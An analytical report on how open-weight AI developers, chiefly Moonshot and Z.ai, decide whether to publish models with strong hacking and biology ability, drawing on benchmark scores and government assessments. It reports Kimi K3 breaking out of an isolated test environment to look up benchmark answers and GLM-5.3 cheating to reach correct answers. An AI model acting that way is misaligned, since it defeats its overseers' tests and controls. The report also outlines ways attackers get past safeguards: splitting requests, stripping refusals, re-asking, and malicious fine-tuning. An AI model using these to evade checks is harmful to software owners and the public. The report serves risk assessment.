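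Moonshot could filter only the new training, so K3.1 Pro presumably keeps whatever K3 had already learned about security. Anyone has been able to download K3 since July.

Filtering also leaves general skills that attackers need. To break into a program, an agent has to read a lot of code, type commands, understand the errors and try something else, as it does in ordinary programming. K3.1 Pro is much better at this than K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it solved 67 per cent of Terminal-Bench 4.0 in tests by Artificial Analysis, up from 13 per cent for K3. It also improved on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they do in real users' sessions. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that K3 was 4.5 per cent worse than the average model at running commands reliably, while K3.1 Pro was 7.9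 per cent better.

### How much hacking ability the filtering removed

Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and Node.js (a program that runs many websites). The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It gets three attempts at each task to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the software's usual protections switched on.

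Constantin gives the scores, including one for a competitor's model that Moonshot also tested.

| Model | Weights | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without filtering | Not published | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Open | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | Open | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 33.3% |

Without filtering, the new model would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3. Filtering reduced that gain by about one sixth, to 47.7 points, so Moonshot still published a model that is much better at hacking than its previous one.

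The effect of filtering looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5 per cent of tasks for the unfiltered version to 19.0 per cent for the released one. But an attacker may be able to make up for much of this by trying more often. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, 81.0 per cent within three attempts would mean about 42 per cent for each attempt. A fourth attempt would then raise the total to 89 per cent, nearly the unfiltered score. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the model may never solve some of them, so a fourth attempt would probably help less than this.

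The test may also be very short. All four scores match a whole number of tasks solved out of 21 (19, 18, 17 and 7). If the test has 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer with filtering, a difference that could easily be luck. A test with 42 or 63 tasks would fit the scores equally well and make the result more reliable. The large improvement over K3 would be hard to explain by luck at any of these sizes.

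The 9.5-point drop from filtering matters mainly because it moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash to below it on this test. Unfiltered, K3.1 Pro would have given attackers a stronger model than the one they could already download from DeepSeek. But the test had only 21 tasks, so the unfiltered version would have been just one task ahead of V4.1-Flash, and the released version was just one task behind.

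### A threshold that rises with closed models

Moonshot compares its model with the strongest existing models, which are closed. It doesn't name a fixed level of hacking ability at which a model would be too dangerous to publish.

Maier reports that Moonshot also said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot has not promised that its future models will trail by three months or any other period. Under the rule as worded, it could publish a model slightly weaker than a closed one that had gone on sale the day before.

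If the statement is right, K3.1 Pro was further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. By Raschka's method, a closed model first reached K3.1 Pro's general level only 52 days before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro. One would expect filtering to cause a longer delay in hacking, although the two comparisons use different tests.

Moonshot may not have needed to filter the data to follow its own rule. That depends on how well the best closed model does on the same test. If it solves 95 per cent of the tasks, Moonshot could have published the unfiltered version too, but if it solves 85 per cent, the rule allowed only the filtered version.

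The table uses an invented example to show how the permitted level changes under Moonshot's rule, and compares that rule with two alternatives. It follows an open developer that finishes a new model every three months. Developers test every model on the same hundred hacking tasks, and in October the best public closed model solves 46 of them. One alternative requires the open developer to score below the best closed model of three months earlier, and the other sets a permanent limit of 60 tasks.

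| Month | Best closed model | Developer's new model | Limit under Moonshot's rule | Limit with a three-month lag | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50 | 45 | 50 | 46 | 60 |
| April | 65 | 58 | 65 | 50 | 60 |
| July | 80 | 78 | 80 | 65 | 60 |

Under Moonshot's rule, the developer can publish all three models immediately. With the three-month lag, it can publish the January model immediately but must hold the April model until July and the July model until October. Under the fixed limit, it can publish the first two but never the third. Moonshot's limit rises by 30 points between January and July.

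The real level has also risen quickly. Moonshot published K3's weights in late July and K3.1 Pro's about a hundred days later, raising the hacking score of its best downloadable model from 33.3 to 81.0 per cent. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found that open models were quickly following closed ones. It reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on Irregular's CyScenarioBench test at the end of 2025, and that closed models were the first to score above zero. Under Moonshot's rule, a developer could not have published a model that solved any of those tasks in December 2025, but would have had more freedom to publish each time a closed model improved.

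American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI therefore largely decide how dangerous a model Moonshot may publish. If they stopped releasing models that were better at hacking, the limit would stay the same, and Moonshot would have to withhold a model once it caught up. Until then, the rule barely restricts Moonshot, which complies as long as its models are behind. Filtering a model that might have met the rule anyway is better evidence of caution than the rule itself.

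### Moonshot's case for publishing

Moonshot argues that open models help defenders because more organisations can use them to inspect and repair their own software, including old systems whose code rarely gets a security review.

The company also argues that hacking ability should spread gradually. If open models improve in small steps behind closed ones, defenders have time to use the closed models to find the flaws that the next open model will be able to exploit. This argument is stronger when the delay is longer, so it is odd that Moonshot's rule doesn't set a minimum delay.

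With a relative threshold, developers also avoid withholding models needlessly. In the example above, suppose a competitor publishes a model that solves 78 tasks. If a developer keeps its own model, which also solves 78, private because of a fixed limit of 60, it prevents very little harm, denies the model to defenders, and gives up whatever it would have gained from publishing.

Some evidence supports the gradual approach, but it covers only a short time. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Claude Mythos had leaked, with more attacks but no sudden change in the level of danger. Anthropic announced Mythos, a closed model, in April and warned about its hacking ability. Lambert estimates that Z.ai's open GLM-5.3 reached comparable ability in August, about twenty weeks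 later. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, he saw little public evidence of new harm.

Researchers then disclosed a rush of critical flaws in widely used software, including the code-hosting system GitLab, during what some people called "Black October". Lambert still largely defends his view, but writes that he is nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" is the right word. He notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. An attacker who can steal files through the Firefox browser, for instance, still has to get people to visit a website set up for the attack.

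The October events can't show whether Moonshot's rule is safe. They happened before the company published K3.1 Pro's weights, and a surge in disclosures can come from defenders finding flaws as well as from criminals using them. The events do suggest that defenders were already busy when Moonshot published the weights. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain.

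### Closed models as the standard of comparison

Moonshot's comparison measures what a closed model can do, but an attacker cares about what its host will let him do. Suppose the best closed model could solve 95 of 100 hacking tasks, but its host blocks nine in ten malicious requests. An attacker would get fewer than ten solved tasks from it. He might get 81 from a less capable model that he downloaded, because no host could block his requests. Releasing that model would then give him much more help without extending the "absolute frontier".

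Attackers do get past the safeguards of closed models, for example by splitting a request into harmless-looking parts, so the real difference may be smaller. Moonshot could argue more strongly that V4.1-Flash, which also has no compulsory safeguards, scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test. Comparing new models with the best downloadable one would measure the added danger more directly. It would also be stricter, because the limit would no longer rise when a closed developer released a stronger model.

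Even that rule could let the level creep upwards if developers chose their tests selectively. A model might score below its competitors on one test and above them on another, and the next developer could then compare its model with the higher score. Reviewing the cumulative trend, as Tse and colleagues propose, would help.

The size of K3.1 Pro protects against some misuse, but criminals can use a copy that someone else runs. The notes to Lambert's podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026) list two companies that sell access to open models after removing their refusals. TechNode reports that Huawei has also announced software support for K3.1 Pro on its AI processors, so the number of possible hosts is growing.

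Removing refusals would not undo Moonshot's filtering, but further training might, because security researchers publish a great deal about past flaws. With the right data, a model of this design can score 90.5 per cent, as Moonshot's unfiltered version did. A cheaper method than retraining is to include security documents in the model's input, which has room for a million tokens. That probably recovers some of the missing knowledge, though a description of a technique in the input is seldom as useful as training on it.

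The rule also leaves out dangers other than hacking by users. Constantin recalls that K3 drew scrutiny in August for breaking out of an isolated test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A model could do this without being better at hacking than any closed model. The rule doesn't cover biology either. K3.1 Pro scored 80.6 on BioMysteryBench, a test of biological problem-solving, while the best closed model in Moonshot's comparison scored 81.9. The test doesn't measure help with weapons, but the scores are too close for a company to rely on closed models being far ahead in biology.

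### What outsiders have measured

Moonshot has not published its hacking test, so outsiders can't check the scores or the claim about closed models. It makes sense to keep the test private, because it contains exploitable flaws in real software and other developers could train on it. Moonshot could still let a government institute run the test, or publish the number of tasks and the closed models' scores.

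Artificial Analysis ran its own security tests at the launch, before the weights were public. Franzen reports these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | 58% | 95% | Daybreak Blue, 93% |
| Cyber Index | 41% | 64% | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, October update, 57% |

The Artificial Analysis tests confirm that K3.1 Pro is much better at security work than K3. Their results differ from Moonshot's on DeepSeek, whose model is seven points behind K3.1 Pro on the Cyber Index but almost five points ahead in Moonshot's test. Both results could be right. According to the podcast notes, the Artificial Analysis tests are defensive, and filtering may have reduced K3.1 Pro's skill at completing an attack more than its skill at finding flaws. Moonshot would presumably welcome that outcome because defenders mostly need to find flaws, although attackers need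 to find them too.

If Daybreak Blue was the best model on the test in the first row, K3.1 Pro extended the frontier by two points. On a strict reading of Moonshot's rule, the company should arguably have kept the weights private. Two points are too few to settle the matter, and Moonshot may not count a defensive test. But it hasn't said which tests it counts, so it can always point to one on which its model is behind.

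NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a security test that American and British officials ran on K3 in July. No government institute appears to have published a similar test of K3.1 Pro since its weights came out. No one seems to have reported the most informative test of data filtering either, which is to train the downloaded model on security material and see how soon it regains the 9.5 points.

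## What release threshold can be inferred from the models already published?

Moonshot has said roughly where its release threshold lies. Outsiders have to infer the other developers' thresholds from what each company has published and withheld. Published models are much better evidence than closed ones.

### Why releases are better evidence than closures

Let **d** stand for how dangerous a developer believes a model to be, and **T** for the developer's release threshold. The developer publishes the weights only if two conditions hold:

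- **d ≤ T**, meaning that the model is not too dangerous by the developer's own standard.
- Publication is worthwhile for other reasons, such as revenue or reputation.

If a developer published a model's weights, both conditions held, so d is a lower bound on the threshold T. If the developer kept the weights private, at least one condition failed, but outsiders usually can't tell which. In that case, d is an upper bound on T only if the developer withheld the weights because of the model's danger.

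A developer's most dangerous published model sets the lower bound on its release threshold, so newer releases usually replace older ones as evidence. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in November 2025 that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Outsiders could learn little from that release about how dangerous a model Moonshot would publish, and the company has since published two much stronger models.

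When a company keeps a model closed without giving a reason, how strongly this suggests that the model exceeds its release threshold depends on how likely the company was to close it anyway. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new flagship exceeds its developer's threshold. If the company also had a 70 per cent chance of closing any flagship for commercial reasons, the closure should raise their estimate only to 26 per cent. If the commercial chance was 5 per cent, their estimate should rise to 83 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why another closed flagship from ByteDance is hardly evidence of danger, whereas one from DeepSeek would be.

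### Developers that may not have measured the danger

A published model gives a lower bound on its developer's release threshold only if the developer knew how dangerous the model was. A company that never tested a model's hacking ability did not compare that ability with any threshold, so the release doesn't show that the company considered that level of danger acceptable. Its managers might have been alarmed by the results if they had tested it.

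Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, may be such a case. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, and noted that Z.ai had reported no results for hacking ability or safeguards. Z.ai also published no safety framework for the model, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Z.ai may have tested the model privately, in which case its release threshold was above GLM-5.2's level. Otherwise, the release shows only that nothing in the company's procedures would have stopped a model of that level.

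Attackers get the same model whether its developer has a high risk threshold or has never assessed the risk, but the two cases lead to different predictions. A developer with a high threshold will keep publishing until a model crosses it. A developer that has never assessed the risk might change its policy after one bad result, or might go on publishing whatever it builds.

Outside tests can settle part of this, because a developer cannot claim ignorance of published results. But a test can inform a release only if its results are published before the weights. Later results can only inform the next release.

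Some developers may also have tested their models too little. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks as released, but 60 after an attacker retrains it. A developer that tested only the released version knowingly accepted a model that could solve 40 tasks, but published one that could be retrained to solve 60.

### The July test of Kimi K3

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. Moonshot therefore had time to read the results before making a release it could not reverse.

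The institutes used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test based on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The score measures progress through 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the program run any code.

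The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and works through 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to TechInformed, the model has to survey the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine, tamper with the system that builds the company's software, and finally copy out data.

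The table's figures come from NIST, CAISI's parent body, except for the average ExploitBench score for the leading American models, which comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
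| Average step reached on the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

K3 could often start an attack on Chrome's engine, but it never took full control. It did better on the simulated network, where it completed one attack. From this, the institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it access.

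With one success in ten attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert the defenders. The simulation had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that its designers had deliberately left open. Its later steps also take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half the work.

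K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop or carry out attacks. The institutes had switched off the separate filters around the American models to measure their full ability, so the table doesn't show how much help an ordinary customer could get from those models.

The assessment was preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes could run only some of their usual hacking tests, and they based their overall estimate of its ability on ExploitBench alone. They also tested the model before anyone could download it, and they do not report any attempt to retrain it for hacking.

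Moonshot published K3's weights on schedule, so its threshold in July was above the level of a model that could sometimes break into a weakly defended network and whose safeguards didn't prevent it. But according to the same report, K3 was far below the best closed models. The release is therefore consistent with either a very high fixed threshold or a relative one, like the rule Moonshot announced in October.

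K3's weakness at hacking may also be a side effect of distillation rather than a result of caution, The Decoder suggests. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain few examples of that skill. Even if the accusation is wrong, K3's low score is poor evidence that Moonshot wanted the model to be weak at hacking.

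### Z.ai measured GLM-5.3 and then published it

GLM-5.3 is better evidence of a threshold, because Z.ai announced how good the model was at hacking before it released the weights. According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, well above Kimi K3. Z.ai evidently considered that level safe enough to publish, at least after an eleven-day delay.

Z.ai had also trained the model for part of this ability. According to Axios, Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise security tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the model improved at building attacks by more than its developers had intended. A company that wanted to keep hacking ability low would be unlikely to choose this training, though Z.ai could reasonably argue that defenders need a model that finds flaws.

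Where GLM-5.3 stands depends heavily on the test. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and trigger known flaws, Z.ai reports 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3, 83.8 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 83.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All eight models on the card score between 77 and 85 per cent. GLM-5.3's lead over Fable 5 is about ten of the 1,507 tasks and could easily be luck.

The models' scores differ much more on ExploitGym, which tests the building of attacks. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in a six-hour version of the test, compared with 247 for Anthropic's model. Under a rule against publishing the world's best hacking model, Z.ai might have had to withhold GLM-5.3 based on its CyberGym score but could have published it based on its ExploitGym score.

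Anthropic decided differently about a model of roughly this level. It announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent on CAISI's version of ExploitBench, close to the 54.4 per cent on Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3. CAISI's version appears slightly harder, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on it and 24.4 per cent on Z.ai's card.

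Anthropic gave danger as its reason for withholding Mythos Preview, so this closure does set an upper bound. In April, Anthropic's threshold for general access was below Mythos Preview's level, even with the company hosting the model and watching for misuse. In August, Z.ai's threshold for publishing weights was above GLM-5.3's level. Z.ai may tolerate more danger, but circumstances had also changed. Nobody else was known to offer a model like Mythos Preview in April, whereas by August several closed models were better than GLM-5.3 at building attacks. Two companies could therefore have made these different decisions using the same threshold, if they measured danger relative to what other available models could do.

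Z.ai's delay suggests another kind of threshold, at which the company takes precautions but still publishes. Z.ai gave a safety reason for delaying GLM-5.3 but not for delaying GLM-5.2, so this threshold probably lies between the two models' scores. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, cited by eWeek, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as the reason for a delay.

Outsiders learned more about GLM-5.3 once the weights were public:

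- CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking in its own assessment on 17 September, which Fasano and colleagues cite.
- Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that it was more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This agrees with Z.ai's own figures.
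- Epoch AI spent only about $1,000 on each of the Firefox attacks it built with the model, which covered six releases of the browser.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it has an interest in making open models look dangerous. But two government institutes and Epoch AI found strong hacking ability independently of Anthropic.

Irregular's results also show how quickly the offensive capability of published models rose. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of the long attack scenarios, although it often got through the early stages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in some multistage attacks. Irregular also found GLM-5.3 breaking instructions in separate tests.

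Most of these results came too late to affect Z.ai's decision in August. If Z.ai publishes a stronger model next, it will already know that outsiders have confirmed its own scores and easily got past the safeguards.

### The delay behind closed models reflects ability more than restraint

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before. On a simulated network, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind and V4-Pro was somewhat further behind. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

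Epoch AI published a similar estimate on 16 October. GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models on Epoch's index of hacking ability, matching the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This doesn't necessarily mean the gap had grown since July, because the two organisations used different tests and closed models had improved sharply in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

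These gaps mostly reflect Chinese developers' limited ability rather than a decision to hold back their most dangerous models. If they were holding back such models, they would probably sell hosted models that were better at hacking than the ones they published. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish their flagships, so they have no known stronger model to hold back. Moonshot did lower one model's hacking score by filtering its training data, but only by 9.5 points on the company's own test.

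The lower bounds on the release threshold have risen about as fast as the developers' skill. A company can't show by its actions that it would withhold a very dangerous model until it has built one. The releases so far fit a high threshold, a relative threshold and no threshold at all almost equally well.

AISI's figures also show that a threshold based only on a model's success rate would leave out part of the danger, because it wouldn't account for how cheaply an attacker can repeat a failed attempt. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Someone could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again a few times.

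### Biology

Chinese developers' releases set a much less certain bound for help with biological weapons. GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biological questions, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that gave long but wrong instructions would do badly on this test even though it would be of little use to an attacker.

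The safety organisation SaferAI also tested ability. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology, and that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Claude refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test with it.

CAISI, by contrast, found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, though it never refused to build an attack on ExploitBench. The SaferAI and CAISI results are compatible, because SaferAI's biology tasks had legitimate uses as well as harmful ones. Users can still get the model's help with harmful tasks by not stating their purpose, or by modifying the downloaded weights so that it no longer refuses.

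If Z.ai knew how capable GLM-5.2 was in biology when it published the model, its threshold for biology is therefore at least as high as that level, which is a few months behind the best closed models. A company might publish a model with considerable hacking ability, which defenders can use too, but withhold one that gave much weaker help with a deadly virus, so its biology threshold can't be inferred from the hacking ability of the models it has published.

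### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it

OpenAI argued in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a developer should test the ways attackers could realistically modify a model. It therefore took the unusual step of training private versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as harmful as possible, a method called malicious fine-tuning, to find out how dangerous the model could become after release.

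Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the procedure. They imagined an attacker who had good engineers and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then carried out the attack themselves:

1. They removed the refusals by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. It went on to refuse almost none of them and kept its general abilities.
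2. For biology, they trained it on expert material, including laboratory procedures with deliberate errors for it to find, and taught it to use a web browser for research.
3. For hacking, they had it practise on 264 puzzles from security competitions, with a command line and common attack tools.
4. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

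The retrained model improved substantially in biology, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and worse on the others. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two models were about equal. The hacking training made little difference. No version of gpt-oss completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, mostly because the model used its time badly, misused its tools or stopped too soon.

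OpenAI then asked whether the retrained model reached "High", a danger level defined in its safety policy. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either biology or hacking. OpenAI also asked whether publishing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already scored about as well.

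OpenAI therefore combined a fixed level with a relative one, and tested the model in close to its most dangerous form. Wallace and colleagues say only that the results contributed to the decision to publish, so High was not necessarily an absolute limit. But outsiders can judge where this model stood on risk much more precisely than they can for most releases, because they know what OpenAI measured and what it compared the results with.

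The test has weaknesses. The researchers had little specialised training data and used fairly simple software around the model. They also didn't retrain the Chinese models, so those models' worst-case ability may have been higher than the comparison suggests. Like Tse and colleagues, they warn that small increases in danger can add up over a series of releases.

Their results also suggest limits to data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the material in several biological datasets before training gpt-oss. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without that reduction, after the researchers removed the refusals from both.

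Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 reports scores only for the model as released, with no test of a version retrained for misuse. Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without filtering comes closer to such a test, but it doesn't cover retraining of the published weights.

GLM-5.3 is a kind of worst-case test of GLM-5.2. According to Z.ai's model card, every improvement between them came from further training on the same base model, including a more than doubled score on ExploitBench. An actor with comparable skill, data and computing power could perhaps have trained the published GLM-5.2 to a similar level. Few attackers have such resources, but the increase was far larger than any OpenAI achieved in hacking with gpt-oss. Testing a model only as released may badly underestimate how capable others can make it.

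### What can be inferred for each developer

The table lists the published model that sets each developer's lower bound on hacking ability, as far as the evidence allows. The percentages come from three different tests, so they can't be compared across rows.

| Developer | Published model | Hacking score | Did the developer know? | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 54.4% on ExploitBench | Yes | None |
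| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 81.0% on Moonshot's test | Yes | The best existing model, by its stated rule |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | 85.7% on Moonshot's test | Unclear | None |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | 78.5% on CyberGym, from Z.ai's card | Unclear | Qwen4-Max, but only if danger was the reason |
| Tencent | Hy4 | – | Probably in part | None |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | – | Unclear | None |
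| MiniMax | M3 | – | Unclear | None |
| ByteDance | Seed-OSS | – | Unclear | None |

Z.ai and Moonshot have revealed the most about their release thresholds, since both published a model after measuring its hacking ability. Z.ai has shown that it will publish a model that can build serious attacks, after a short delay. Moonshot has shown that it will publish a model that solves about four-fifths of the company's own hacking tasks, and that it prefers to lower the score a little first. Moonshot is also the only developer whose threshold has a known upper bound.

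DeepSeek has published a model that scored even higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Moonshot ran that test after DeepSeek had released the weights. Unless DeepSeek had comparable results of its own, the release is weak evidence of what score it would knowingly accept. Its next flagship will be more informative, particularly since the company now requires a separate approval before publishing weights.

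Alibaba's release of Qwen3.8-Max sets only a low minimum for its threshold, because the model is weaker at hacking than its general ability suggests. According to Z.ai's model card, it scores 78.5 per cent on CyberGym, where most strong models score about the same, but solves only 26 of 869 tasks on the six-hour version of ExploitGym, a fifth of GLM-5.3's total. Alibaba may therefore have published it without coming near any limit on hacking ability. If Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed because it was dangerous, the threshold lies between the two models, but if the reason was revenue, the threshold could be far above both.

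Tencent published a document on its safety tests of Hy4, so it presumably knew something about the model's dangers. Baidu and MiniMax have also published capable models. If they measured how dangerous those models were, their release thresholds are at least as high as the levels they found. Without comparable hacking scores, outsiders can't say how much danger those levels represent.

ByteDance's releases provide the least evidence about a release threshold. The company has published only small models, which any developer with a threshold would probably allow, and it has not explained why it keeps the large ones closed. Its releases so far are consistent with the strictest threshold of the eight developers or with no threshold at all.
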